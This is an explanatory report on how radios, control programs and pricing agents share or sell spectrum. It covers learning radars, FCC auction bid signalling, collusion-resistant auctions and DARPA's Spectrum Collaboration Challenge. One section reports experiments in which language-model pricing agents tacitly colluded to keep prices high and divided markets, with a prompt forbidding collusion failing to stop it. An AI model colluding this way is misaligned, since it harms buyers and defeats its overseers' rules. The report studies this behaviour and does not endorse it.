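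The rule did much worse than the learners when three radars shared the band. The table gives the averages in MHz for one of the recorded environments, with all three radars using the same method. M-FOS, which Elliott and colleagues developed from an earlier algorithm, uses an evolutionary search to adjust settings such as the learning rate. PPO is a common learning method that limits how much a policy can change in one update.

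| Method | Bandwidth used | Bandwidth in collision | Shift in frequency between pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-and-avoid | 61.1 | 40.7 | 15.6 |
| PPO | 42.6 | 13.9 | 0.02 |
| Deep Q-learning | 12.3 | 3.2 | 24.5 |
| M-FOS | 10.2 | 2.0 | 0.09 |

Radars with different learning methods could also share the band. When three radars each used a different method, they collided over an average of 1.2 MHz.

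Sense-and-avoid fails here partly because a radar transmits in only one of every 20 snapshots, but its frequencies stay reserved between pulses. A radio that checks a single snapshot will usually find those frequencies empty and take them. The learners could discover the reservations because they received a penalty for intruding.

The rule also takes as much bandwidth as it can find. Three radars that each use 61 MHz cannot fit into a 100 MHz band. The M-FOS radars had settled close to the allowed minimum of about 10 MHz, so three of them could easily fit. Elliott and colleagues did not test a reactive rule that was limited to a narrow signal or remembered earlier pulses, though they acknowledge that a longer memory might help.

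In a test of five radars, each using a different method, one that kept the same randomly chosen set of frequencies throughout did surprisingly well. It scored higher than deep Q-learning in one of the two recorded environments, and higher than both deep Q-learning and PPO in the simulated one. M-FOS had the highest score in all three environments.

The learners also had a strong reason to cooperate. They all had the same reward function, which weighted a unit of colliding bandwidth about 30 times as heavily as a unit of clear bandwidth. Radars whose owners cared more about their own bandwidth might behave differently. The recorded traffic could not react to the radars. The radars had found compatible choices in training, but the researchers switched off random exploration during the final tests, so the tests do not show whether the radars would keep to those choices while still exploring.

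### Control programs within one mobile network

A mobile operator can have this problem inside its own network. The O-RAN standards let an operator run control programs from different suppliers on a common controller. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the standards, distinguishes three types of conflict between these programs.

In a direct conflict, two programs change the same setting. For example, one raises a cell's transmit power to reach more phones, and another lowers it to save energy. In an indirect conflict, they change different settings that affect the same thing. An antenna's tilt and the threshold for handing a phone over to the next cell both influence which phones a cell serves, so one program can undo the other's work without changing the same setting. In an implicit conflict, the settings and goals seem unrelated. A program that switches off quiet cells at night may increase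 the number of dropped calls, which another program is meant to reduce.

Taking turns does not resolve every direct conflict. If one program raises the power to 40 watts whenever it is lower, and another cuts it to 20 watts whenever it is higher, no setting satisfies both, so they will keep reversing each other's changes even when they take turns.

Unlike the owners of neighbouring Wi-Fi networks, the operator has authority over both programs. It can give one of them priority or limit the range in which each may act. The controller can detect a direct conflict by comparing the programs' requests before it makes any change. To predict an indirect conflict, it needs a model of how the settings interact. An implicit conflict may become apparent only when network performance worsens.

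## Collusion in the sale and pricing of spectrum

A licence holder can rent out part of its band, and software can set the rent and change it from hour to hour. Agents then compete over the price of spectrum as well as its use. Coordination usually helps radios that share a crowded channel, but sellers may use it to charge buyers more.

The same learned behaviour can be harmless or harmful, depending on who else wants the channel. Two radios that learn to take turns on a channel avoid collisions, and this harms no one if no other radio wants to use it. But if a third radio does, the turn-taking shuts it out, because every packet it sends collides. Turn-taking is collusion only if it harms someone else, so an observer has to know how it affects others as well as what the participants do.

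Whether coordination looks harmful also depends on what it is compared with. In Čagalj and colleagues' simulation, cheating Wi-Fi stations first fought each other, then enlarged their contention windows together. The change helped everyone, and the stations that obeyed the standard got about seven times as much throughput as during the fight. But an equal division of the same total would have given each obedient station three times as much again.

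The usual benchmark for prices is the Nash equilibrium of a market that opens only once, and economists call prices above that level supracompetitive. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, define algorithmic collusion broadly as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. A stricter test is whether sellers keep prices high by punishing a seller that cuts its price and then returning to the high price, a strategy that can make undercutting unprofitable. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calls this pattern the signature of tacit collusion, which is collusion without an explicit agreement. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so it may not cover software that merely learns to keep prices high.

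### Two licence holders that set prices

Dusit Niyato and Ekram Hossain modelled a market of this kind in *Competitive Pricing for Spectrum Sharing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2008). Several licence holders set prices for secondary users, who have no licence and buy more from holders that charge less. A holder that rents out spectrum has less left for its own customers. The example below is a simplified version with two holders, and it leaves out this loss.

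Holders A and B each post a price per megahertz. The number of megahertz that A rents out is

A's sales = 12 − 2 × A's price + B's price

and B's sales follow the same formula with the prices exchanged. A's profit, its price multiplied by its sales, is highest when A charges (12 + B's price) ÷ 4. If both holders choose their prices this way, both charge 4, which is the one-shot equilibrium. Their joint profit would be highest if both charged 6. In the table, the buyers' surplus is what the spectrum is worth to them minus what they pay.

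| | Price | Sales of each holder | Profit of each holder | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 |
| Highest joint profit | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

At the higher price, the holders together gain 8 and the buyers lose 28. The difference of 20 is the value of spectrum that buyers would have used but that now stays idle.

Each holder is tempted to undercut the other. If B charges 6, A does best by charging 4.5, which raises its profit from 36 to 40.5 and cuts B's to 27. Suppose B would respond by charging the competitive price of 4 for good. By the same reasoning as in the power contest, A then keeps to the high price if its discount factor δ satisfies

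δ ≥ (40.5 − 36) ÷ (40.5 − 32) = 0.53

This is far above the threshold of 0.036 in the power contest, because an undercutter gains 4.5 at once and loses only 4 in each later round. A single round of punishment cannot deter it, however patient it is, but two rounds can if δ is at least 0.67. But unlike radios, sellers can read one another's posted prices, so they know who deviated.

Pricing software would not necessarily arrive at the high price. If both holders start at 6 and each keeps choosing the best reply to the other's last price, they move to 4.5, then 4.13, then 4.03, and settle at the competitive price. *On Oligopoly Spectrum Allocation Game in Cognitive Radio Networks with Capacity Constraints* (2009) tested three programmed rules for two sellers with limited market information. Two of the rules quickly reached the Nash equilibrium in numerical tests. Under the third, prices could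 become chaotic, depending on the learning rate.

*Quality Sensitive Price Competition in Spectrum Oligopoly* (2014) proves that collusion is possible in a market where channels differ in quality. The market has a single equilibrium if the sellers compete only once, but if they compete repeatedly, there is also an equilibrium in which each earns almost as much as it would under full collusion. The proof does not show whether learning sellers would find that equilibrium.

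### Signals in the American auctions of the 1990s

Human bidders found ways to coordinate when the FCC began to auction licences. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) explains the incentive with an example of two bidders and two identical licences. Each bidder values a second licence as much as the first, and believes the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Both licences have the same price, which rises until the bidders want only two in total. A bidder who values each licence at 80 gains 80 by settling for one at the start, while the price is still zero. Holding out for both, against a rival who wants one, would bring only 64 on average. Both bidders therefore settle for one immediately, and the government receives nothing.

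They can do this without communicating because the licences are identical, but when licences differ, bidders have to work out who will take which. The auction that Cramton and Schwartz studied ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and offered 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 local markets. The FCC published every bid and the bidder's name after each round, and the auction ended after a round with no new bids. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran into the millions, so a bidder could use the last three digits to send a message at almost no cost.

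USWest and McLeod, for example, were both bidding for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, that McLeod had held since round 24. To get it back, McLeod had to bid $345,000, which was $58,000 more than its earlier bid. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 for another licence McLeod held, in Marshalltown. McLeod then stopped bidding for Rochester, and USWest won it.

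A bidder could also make a punishment clear without a code. NorthCoast was competing with NextWave for Canton, Ohio, when it outbid NextWave in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had led for more than 100 rounds. NextWave paid more to win back Harrisburg and gave up Canton.

Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids and identified 37 episodes of this kind, 23 of them with coded bids. In 19 episodes, the bidder that sent the signal placed the winning bid on the licence it wanted within five rounds. Six of the 153 bidders used such signals regularly, and they won about 40 per cent of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered.

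On the two blocks of licences open to large companies, these six paid an average of $2.52 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. Sprint, which did not signal and paid $6.16, accounted for part of the gap. After allowing for Sprint and for differences between the markets, the researchers still estimated prices of $3.06 for signalling bidders and $4.41 for the rest.

Cramton and Schwartz estimate that signalling reduced revenue by only $12 million to $18 million on the licences that bidders won with it, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. They argue that this estimate leaves out most of the harm, because bidders punish one another only when cooperation breaks down. Where the threat of punishment was enough, prices would have stayed low without any visible signal. This is plausible, but they infer it from the six bidders having paid less, and those bidders may have had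 other advantages. Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence circumstantial and make no claim about what any bidder intended.

The FCC later made bidders choose from a list of fixed increments, which left no spare digits for messages. Bidders could still signal by retaliating, as NorthCoast had done, just as radios without a message channel can signal by colliding. Cramton and Schwartz recommend more competition as a better protection, because signalling bidders had a much smaller price advantage on the block with stiffer competition.

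### Auctions designed to resist collusion

Engineers have proposed automated markets in which a broker would repeatedly auction short spectrum leases to nearby wireless users. K. J. Ray Liu's group at the University of Maryland designed an auction of this kind in 2008. Spectrum differs from most goods because several buyers can win the same band if they are too far apart to interfere with each other, and this creates new ways to collude.

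In *Collusion-Resistant Multi-Winner Spectrum Auction for Cognitive Radio Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues explain the problem using an example with four users. User 1 values the band at 15. Users 2, 3 and 4 value it at 6, 10 and 4, and can share it with one another but not with user 1. The best allocation gives the band to users 2, 3 and 4, who together value it at 20.

Under VCG, a standard pricing rule, each winner pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. Without user 2, the band would go to user 1, who values it at 15. With user 2, the other two winners together get a value of 14, so user 2 pays the difference of 1. The three winners pay only 6 in total.

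This rule gives losing bidders a reason to collude. Suppose users 2, 3 and 4 actually value the band at 2, 6 and 2, a total of 10, while user 1 values it at 15 and so should win. If users 2, 3 and 4 all bid the higher values from the earlier example, they win the band instead, pay 1, 5 and 0, and each make a profit.

Liu's group treats each set of users who can share the band as a single bidder. The winning set pays the highest total that the losers bid, which is 15 in the original example. The winners divide this payment so that their profits are as equal as possible:

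| Winner | Value | VCG price | Price in the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 2 | 6 | 1 | 4.33 |
| User 3 | 10 | 5 | 8.33 |
| User 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Total | 20 | 6 | 15 |

The colluding losers would now have to pay 15 for a band worth 10 to them, so the scheme is no longer profitable. A stricter version of the design also prevents winners from subletting the band at a profit. It requires every subset of winners to pay at least as much as the losers who could replace them would be willing to pay.

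In simulations with 8 to 20 users, the new prices raised the seller's revenue by about 15 to 30 per cent compared with VCG. Under VCG, users who sublet the band took more than 10 per cent of its total value on average, and up to half in the worst case. The stricter version stopped this completely, but it requires the broker to solve a separate allocation problem for nearly every subset of winners, about a thousand problems for ten winners and a million for twenty. The design also does not deal with bidding rings, whose members all lower their bids, so the researchers rely on a minimum price from earlier work for those.

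*Tackling Bidder Collusion in Dynamic Spectrum Auctions (Extended)*, by Zhou, Sala and Zheng, describes another weakness: a bidder who would otherwise lose can pay a winner to bid low. In the paper's example, users A and C can share a band and value it at 2 and 99. User B values it at 100 but cannot share it with them. Without collusion, A and C win and pay 100 between them, which leaves C a profit of 0.5. If C secretly agrees to bid almost nothing, B wins and pays only 2.1. B can easily pay C more than 0.5 for its help, and the seller loses nearly all its revenue.

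The DC2 auction design limits the influence of a few colluding bidders. The broker first sorts users into groups that can share a band, without looking at their bids. It then sets a price in each group using a randomised method, so that changing a few bids will probably leave the price the same. Finally, it gives the available channels to the groups with the highest estimated revenue.

The broker can choose how much protection against collusion to provide. In simulations, an auction with an 80 per cent chance that no pair could gain by colluding earned 5 per cent less revenue than an auction without protection. The loss rose to 14 per cent when the same assurance covered groups of up to four, and to 21 per cent for groups of up to eight. The broker can prevent collusion completely only by ignoring the bids and posting a fixed price, and then there is no limit to how much revenue it may lose.

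### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

These auction designs target bidders who deliberately coordinate their bids. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simulated sellers can reach high prices without any plan to do so. As Lee describes the experiment, two sellers of competing products repeatedly set prices and used Q-learning to learn only from their own payoffs. They reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. They also passed the stricter test, because they learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. A Q-table can hold such a strategy if its states include the latest prices, because it can then store different responses to a rival's high price and to a price cut.

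Critics doubt that firms would use such sellers. Fish and colleagues note that Q-learning requires long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit the trained algorithm.

Researchers also dispute whether the high prices reflect coordination at all. According to Lee's review, Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) showed that insufficient exploration can produce prices that only look collusive. Suppose the two licence holders both stop experimenting while they happen to charge 6, and neither has learned to punish the other. Buyers pay as much as they would under collusion, but a holder that tried 4.5 would earn 40.5 in every later round, so the high price would last only until one of them tested a cut.

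Lee reports that Asker and colleagues found that prices also depend on whether sellers' algorithms learn from counterfactual payoffs, meaning what the sellers would have earned at prices they did not charge. A licence holder charging 6 that could calculate these payoffs would discover the advantage of charging 4.5 without trying it. The people who choose the learning method can therefore affect what buyers pay without intending to collude.

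Evidence from real markets is less detailed but harder to dismiss as an artifact of simulation. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. They could not observe the software's strategies.

### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because their developers have already trained them. Fish and colleagues had two language-model agents set prices in a simulated market like Calvano's. After each round, each agent received both prices and its own sales, but never the demand formula. The researchers told the agents to pursue long-term profit, without mentioning retaliation, price wars, or that the competitor was a computer. The agents soon set prices above the competitive level.

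Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, with another version that mentioned that a lower price could increase sales.

The researchers also tested whether an agent's written reasoning affects its prices. They reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced the agent's reasoning with text from another run that recommended avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, and unlike the Q-learners, the agents had not learned it through long trial-and-error training in this market. Fish and colleagues leave open what in a model's original training produces it. In the August 2026 version of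 their paper, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a newer and more capable model.

Competing firms may use different models, so Lee tested markets with four sellers and mixed them. The models were inexpensive versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum, and each market ran for 200 rounds. Lee measured collusion with an index that Calvano and colleagues had used:

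collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the example of the two licence holders, a profit of 34 each would give an index of 0.5. When all four sellers used the same model, the average index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained nothing by this measure, but buyers did not benefit, because the sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. A low index can therefore mean that sellers charged so much that they lost customers.

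Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Only the market with one seller of each type was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini opened with the highest prices and tended to raise prices in mixed markets, but it earned less there than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. Because it retaliated so rarely, the threat of punishment may explain only part of the high prices.

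Language-model sellers can also divide a market between them. Lin and colleagues (2024), whose study Lee describes, had two firms decide how much of two products to sell. Each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Two radios that settle on separate channels behave similarly, but the firms' customers are left with a single seller for each product. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested remedies in this market. Lee reports that an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, while a prompt prohibiting it did not.

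No published experiment appears to show learning radios, or separately trained programs that sell spectrum, learning to collude on its price. Their ability to do so may depend on what they can observe. *Institutional AI* points out that the stability of collusion between Q-learning sellers depends on timing and observability. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues and by Lee, language-model sellers received every rival's price after each round. Sellers that leased spectrum through private contracts would often not know that a rival had undercut them, so they could not punish that rival.

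## The DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

In most of the experiments described so far, one group of researchers designed every radio and chose every reward. In DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which ran from 2016 to 2019, rival teams built their own radio networks and had to share a band. Prize money depended on a scoring rule, so the contest also shows how separately designed networks respond to incentives. It was not a controlled experiment, because DARPA changed the scoring, the scenarios and the number of radios during the contest.

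DARPA (2016) contrasted the contest with its earlier challenges, which had rewarded teams that dominated their competitors. Paul Tilghman, the programme manager, said that this time "the team that shares most intelligently is going to win". *Overview of the Colosseum* (Coleman, McKeever and colleagues, 2019) reports that thirty teams from five countries signed up and that DARPA awarded more than $17 million in prizes.

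DARPA already knew that separately designed radios could interact badly. It had held a smaller Spectrum Challenge in 2013 and 2014, which IEEE Spectrum covered. In one of the challenge's two tournaments, pairs of teams raced to deliver 15,000 packets and were free to interfere with each other. In the preliminary round they interfered so much that sometimes neither team could send or receive anything, and DARPA adjusted the contest to reduce this. In the other tournament, three teams shared the spectrum. The team that delivered the most packets won the match and added the runner-up's total to its own, which helped it in later rounds. This gave it a reason to avoid interfering with the runner-up, but not with the third team.

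In one match of the 2014 final, a team began by transmitting a signal that drew its logo on the spectrogram, the display of which frequencies are in use. The signal somehow prevented the rival team's program from registering and starting to transmit, which surprised both teams and the organiser.

### Real radios in an emulated environment

For the new contest, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built a test bed called Colosseum. It had 128 programmable radios, each with its own server. The radios were real, but their signals travelled by cable through an emulator, which altered them as distance, buildings and movement would have. Colosseum was therefore more realistic than the simulations in earlier sections, though it was not a field test.

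In the later stages of the contest, each team had ten radios and up to five teams shared a match. The teams submitted their software beforehand and could not intervene once a match began. The software had to carry calls, video and files between the team's own radios in scenarios such as a squad of soldiers crossing Austin, a shopping mall, or a wildfire response. Some scenarios included incumbents or jammers.

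One radio in each team acted as a gateway, with a wired connection to the other teams' gateways. The networks used this side channel to report where their radios were, which frequencies they were using or planned to use, and how well they were scoring. The messages had a common format, so networks could coordinate even if they could not decode one another's radio signals. The networks therefore had far more information than the independent learners in earlier sections, although no team knew how its rivals' software made decisions.

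### Two networks, then three, then five

The first preliminary event, in December 2017, had 475 matches among 19 teams, with five radios per team and at most three teams in a match. DARPA (2017) found that when two networks shared the spectrum, the best teams adapted so that both could transmit with little interference. Sharing among three networks remained difficult. Tilghman said this was because fewer strategies satisfy three networks at once than satisfy two.

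The number of pairs also grows quickly, from one among two networks to three among three and ten among five, and a change that helps one pair may harm another. Kurien (2018), whose colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed some of the scenarios, gives an example in *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*. As interference grew, two teams moved out of each other's way, while the third suffered interference from both.

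Kurien also explains that networks too far apart to interfere with one another do best if each uses the whole band, but networks in a congested area have to coordinate. Several scenarios moved from one condition to the other to test whether the software would detect the change.

A year later, matches had up to five networks and 50 radios. *Jammers, wildfires and malls* (Hill, 2018) describes the deciding test. Each team first had 5 megahertz to itself, as under a traditional licence, to set a performance baseline. DARPA then removed the boundaries between the teams' frequencies. To pass, a team had to beat its own baseline and leave the four other networks in the match performing above theirs.

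Six of the eight teams that reached this test passed it. DARPA (2018) called this the first time that autonomous collaboration had outperformed the status quo. Each team had five attempts, so the result shows that sharing could beat a fixed plan, but not how reliably. It also provides little evidence about machine learning in particular, because some teams used deep learning, others conventional optimisation and a few hand-written rules.

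### When the lowest score counts for everyone

*Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the final report from Embedded Intelligence Research, the company behind Team Zylinium, describes the third year's scoring rule. Each second, a team earned points for every stream of traffic that had met its speed and delay requirements for a set number of seconds in a row. A team could therefore lose many seconds of points to a short burst of interference.

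The points that a team received also depended on the others. If any team in the match scored below a threshold, every team received the lowest team's score for that second. If all teams were above the threshold, each kept its own score. The following example has five teams, A to E, and a threshold of 50:

| Situation | Scores for traffic delivered (A, B, C, D, E) | Scores received |
|---|---|---|
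| A uses many channels | 80, 70, 65, 60, 40 | 40 each |
| A gives up some channels to E | 70, 70, 65, 60, 52 | 70, 70, 65, 60, 52 |
| A then takes some channels from D | 76, 70, 65, 54, 52 | 76, 70, 65, 54, 52 |
| A takes more channels from D | 80, 70, 65, 48, 52 | 48 each |

A delivers less traffic when it helps E over the threshold, but the score it receives rises from 40 to 70. A can then gain 6 points at D's expense, because the rule does not protect a team that stays above the threshold. But if A takes slightly too much and D drops to 48, A loses 28 points. A selfish network therefore does best by helping the weakest team over the threshold and then taking whatever it can without pushing any team back below it.

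### Why the final rewarded aggression

Ten teams competed in the championship in Los Angeles in October 2019. Each of the first five rounds eliminated one team. In these rounds, each team's total score from all its matches was compared with that of every other remaining team. If one team in a match failed to reach the threshold, all five teams in that match lost ground to the teams that were not in it.

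The final round had only five teams, which all played in every match. Teams received points for their rank in each match instead of their scores. Embedded Intelligence Research points out that the worst outcome for a team that jammed all the others was now a draw.

In the second row of the table, team E comes last with 52. If E jams D until D's score drops from 60 to 45, all five teams receive 45, and a match that continued this way would end in a tie. In an elimination round, E would have lost 7 points per second relative to the teams outside the match. The final had no such teams, so the lower score would not hurt E's ranking, and E would avoid last place.

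A team could also gain rank by harming a rival, as long as scores stayed above the threshold. Team C, with a score of 65, could overtake Team B by reducing B's score from 70 to 60, even if C delivered no more traffic. Harming a single rival helped less in the elimination rounds, where a team only had to avoid the lowest places. When rank decides the prize, a selfish player is hard to distinguish from a jammer, because the selfish player can also gain by harming a rival.

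Jameel, Mohamed and colleagues (2020), who competed for Purdue University, write in *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* that the threshold meant no team could win simply by being greedy. This held in the final in a narrow sense, because pushing a rival below the threshold led to a draw, not a win. But the threshold no longer deterred a team that expected to lose.

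The runner-up, MarmotE, changed its behaviour accordingly. Team leader Peter Volgyesi says in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA spectrum challenge finale* (2019) that altruism was essential for surviving the elimination rounds and that full competition was the winning strategy in the final. MarmotE's radios transmitted at full power over all available spectrum when the other teams were above the threshold, and pulled back otherwise.

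GatorWings, from the University of Florida, won the $2 million first prize by a single point after nearly being eliminated twice. The margin was too small for the final ranking to show much about which design was best. In *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, the team's co-leader, Shea, lists "channels to jam" among the settings its radios could adapt. He concludes that the reward structure determines how networks share spectrum.

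### How Zylinium's radios became aggressive

Zylinium, a three-person start-up, came third. Embedded Intelligence Research says a main reason was that the team realised only late how aggressive its rivals would be. Its radios had used only as much spectrum as their traffic required, and had accepted a lower score when greedier teams were present. In practice matches towards the end of the third year, other teams began to take more than what Zylinium considered their fair share. The report describes Zylinium's design as poorly suited to this kind of competition.

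Zylinium then added two aggressive modes. In the first, its network used much more spectrum than it needed in order to disrupt other teams. In the second, several of its radios transmitted at the same time on different channels instead of taking turns. This increased both the power of each radio's signal and the interference to other teams, much like the escalation in the power contest.

The gateway checked the scores once a second and followed these rules:

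- If the weakest team's reported score was above 75 per cent of the threshold, the network entered the first aggressive mode.
- If its own score was still below 80 per cent of what its software had predicted, it entered the second.
- If the weakest team fell back below 75 per cent, the network became less aggressive, by one step every three seconds.
- If Zylinium itself was the weakest team, it went straight to the most aggressive mode.

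With a threshold of 50, the first rule takes effect when the weakest team reaches 37.5. If that team is at 40, every team still receives 40, so taking more spectrum cannot raise Zylinium's score and may lower everyone's by causing interference. One possible reason for starting early is that a stream earned nothing until it had run successfully for several seconds, so a network that waited until every team had passed the threshold would have started earning its extra points later.

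Even in its aggressive modes, the software gave weak teams some protection. It ignored channel requests from teams above the threshold but still avoided the channels of teams below it.

The report shows how these rules worked in a practice match in which five teams shared 20 megahertz. Zylinium normally used 7 megahertz, more than an equal share of 4, although networks far enough apart can use the same frequencies. During the first two of the match's three stages, Zylinium repeatedly jumped to 17 megahertz when the weakest team rose above the 75 per cent mark and returned to 7 when that team fell back. Another team made similar jumps but took longer to withdraw.

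The bursts may have pushed the weakest team back below the mark. If so, hand-written rules produced an oscillation like those among learning radios. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

In the third stage, the weakest team stopped reporting its score. Zylinium's software then treated that team as having left the match and stopped holding back to help it. The software therefore protected a struggling network only while that network kept reporting its score.

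People who had read the rules programmed much of the radios' behaviour in the contest. Zylinium's engineers chose the modes and the percentages that triggered them. Several times a year, MarmotE's engineers discussed how to interpret the rules, and these discussions led to major changes of strategy even in the final weeks. The contest is therefore good evidence of how engineers respond to a scoring rule and what happens when their programs interact. It doesn't show whether learning radios would have discovered the same tactics from their scores.

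### What a team above the threshold could hide

The rules required a team below the threshold to report its actual score over the side channel, but a team at or above the threshold could report the threshold instead. If the threshold was 50, teams with scores of 52 and 80 could both report 50.

A network that wanted more spectrum then could not tell which rival could lose some without falling below the threshold. Taking a channel from the team with 80 might lower that team's score by a few points and affect nobody else, but taking one from the team with 52 might push it below the threshold and reduce everyone's score. When all teams reported the threshold, a network also could not tell whether it was winning or how its choices were affecting the others.

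The hand-written rules that GatorWings used show why a team might want to hide its lead. Bowyer, Greene and colleagues describe them in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access*. When every rival was above the threshold, GatorWings added channels in proportion to the difference in scores if a rival reported a higher score than its own, and only one channel at a time if none did. A rival with a large lead could therefore get GatorWings to add fewer channels at a time by reporting only the threshold.

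DARPA checked some of the information that teams sent about their scores and spectrum use, but some reports were still inaccurate. In one match that Bowyer and colleagues studied, both rivals reported high scores when their real scores were low. Zylinium found that some teams reported the wrong positions for their radios, so its software capped distances at 5 kilometres. These errors may have been accidental, but they still affected other networks' decisions.

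### Sharing information and sensing alone

In the first year, Zylinium's radios relied only on sensing. Each radio looked for free frequencies by itself, and together they scattered their transmissions across the band, which left other teams few steady gaps. In the second year, the gateway chose one list of channels for the whole network, using both the radios' measurements and the frequencies that other teams had announced. The announced frequencies tended to change less than the measurements did.

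Late that year, Zylinium switched off the part of its software that used the other teams' announcements. Embedded Intelligence Research reports that the teams' common score was much higher when the software used the announcements than when the network relied on sensing alone. The report presents this as an example, not a series of controlled tests, so the size of the benefit in other matches is uncertain.

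Zylinium could ignore the messages it received, but nobody could turn off the side channel for all teams. Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues point out in *SC2 CIL* that the contest therefore never measured the channel's overall effect. They built a simpler test with real radios that transmitted over the air. Between 8 and 40 pairs of radios each picked one of 32 channels at random in every time slot. In half of the tests, each pair also learned which channels the others had picked. If N other pairs had announced the same channel, a pair transmitted with probability

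1 ÷ (N + 1)

and otherwise waited. Two pairs on the same channel would each transmit half the time, for example, and four pairs a quarter of the time.

The researchers measured throughput as a percentage of what the pairs could have achieved without interference. The announcements raised throughput by about 5 percentage points with 8 pairs and by more than 12 with 40. When 40 pairs choose at random, a given pair has its channel to itself in only about 29 per cent of slots, so a rise of 12 points is a relative gain of roughly 40 per cent.

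A better rule might have gained more, because a pair that expected a collision could only wait, not move to a free channel. On the other hand, all pairs announced their choices truthfully and followed the same rule. The test included no radios that might send misleading announcements or transmit regardless of what others had announced.

### Hand-written rules against a learner

GatorWings developed two versions of the software that chose its channels. One, which the team called an expert system, used hand-written rules to adjust the number of channels according to the scores. With two rivals, for example, it quickly gave up channels if both were well below the threshold and GatorWings was doing much better. If only one was far below, it kept the same number of channels but avoided that rival's. It chose uncontested and unused channels first and those of struggling rivals last.

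Bowyer and colleagues wanted a learner because these rules could not adapt to individual rivals or scenarios, they could take time to settle, and the number of channels could oscillate. But they could not let a learner control everything, because with 40 channels, ten time slots per channel and 90 sender-receiver pairs, there were about 90⁴⁰⁰ possible schedules.

The learner therefore decided only how much of each rival's spectrum GatorWings should also use. It had a separate table for each rival, which the software recognised from the characteristics of its messages. The state consisted of five pieces of information:

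- GatorWings' score relative to the threshold
- the rival's reported score relative to the threshold
- whether the rival had the lowest score in the match
- how much spectrum the rival was using
- how much of that spectrum GatorWings was using too

After rounding, there were 80,000 possible states for each rival. The learning method, SARSA, resembles Q-learning but updates each estimate using the next action taken instead of the best one available. The reward was the match score. The team trained the learner on data from earlier matches, and a neural network filled in table entries for situations the data did not cover.

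The researchers then compared ten pairs of matches on Colosseum. In each pair, GatorWings faced the same two rivals in the Austin scenario, once with the rules and once with the learner. The final scores were about equal in five pairs, the rules did better in four, and the learner did better in one.

Ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and conditions within a pair were not identical because the teams could be in different positions. In the pair that the learner won, its network was at one end of a row of three, while in the other match the network that followed the rules was in the middle. The difference in position may explain part of the learner's advantage, though the learner also used many more channels in the last stage.

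In another pair, the rules produced a much higher score with far fewer channels in the last stage. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that the learner sometimes used too many channels because its training mixed matches with different layouts. Taking many channels earns many points and does little harm when networks are far apart. The learner had no direct information about the layout, so it may have learned to take many channels because that worked best on average, and done so even where it was harmful. If so, better information about distances could make the learner less aggressive without changing the reward.

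The learner handled misleading reports better than the rules did. In the match where both rivals overstated their scores, the rules kept adding channels because everyone seemed to be doing well. The learner, which had a table for each rival, chose far fewer channels. The difference did not affect the result, because those two rivals never passed the threshold in any match the researchers observed.

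These results differ from those of Elliott and colleagues, whose learning radars did far better than the sense-and-avoid rule when three radars shared a band. But an experienced engineer had tuned the GatorWings rules, which used much more information than the sense-and-avoid rule, including the rivals' reported scores and positions.

In the last few weeks of the contest, rival teams rapidly changed their strategies and probably their radios. According to Shea, the learner could not keep up, and GatorWings switched to the hand-written rules. The learner's tables described how rivals used to behave, and the team did not have enough new matches to retrain it. Shea suggests that the learner would probably have needed more exploration and a way to switch between policies.

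DARPA (2019) nevertheless credited GatorWings' use of reinforcement learning when it announced the team's win. Shea's account is stronger evidence about which software the team used, because he co-led it. The win therefore does not prove that a learned policy beat hand-written ones.

### A later test without rivals

After the contest, Shea and Wong tested a neural network on Colosseum under more controlled conditions in *A Deep Q-Learning Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Experiment*. Five teams of ten radios shared 20 megahertz in a version of the Austin scenario. All five teams used the same radio design and the same trained network, which decided every second how many of the 20 channels a team should use, while hand-written rules still chose which ones.

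The researchers set the threshold at the highest possible score, so all five teams always received the score of the lowest-scoring team. This removed the competitive part of the original contest, because a team could gain nothing by outdoing the others.

With the learned policy, the teams averaged 16,751 points over five test runs, 48 per cent more than the 11,313 they averaged when each had a fixed share of four channels. A single team alone on the band scored 26,058.

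The improvement came from using some channels twice. In one run, each of the five teams used five channels most of the time, which would require 25 channels without sharing. Three teams that were close together took separate sets of five. The other two were far enough apart to share the remaining five without harmful interference. The network had learned only how many channels to request. Hand-written rules determined which teams could share channels, based on the distances between them.

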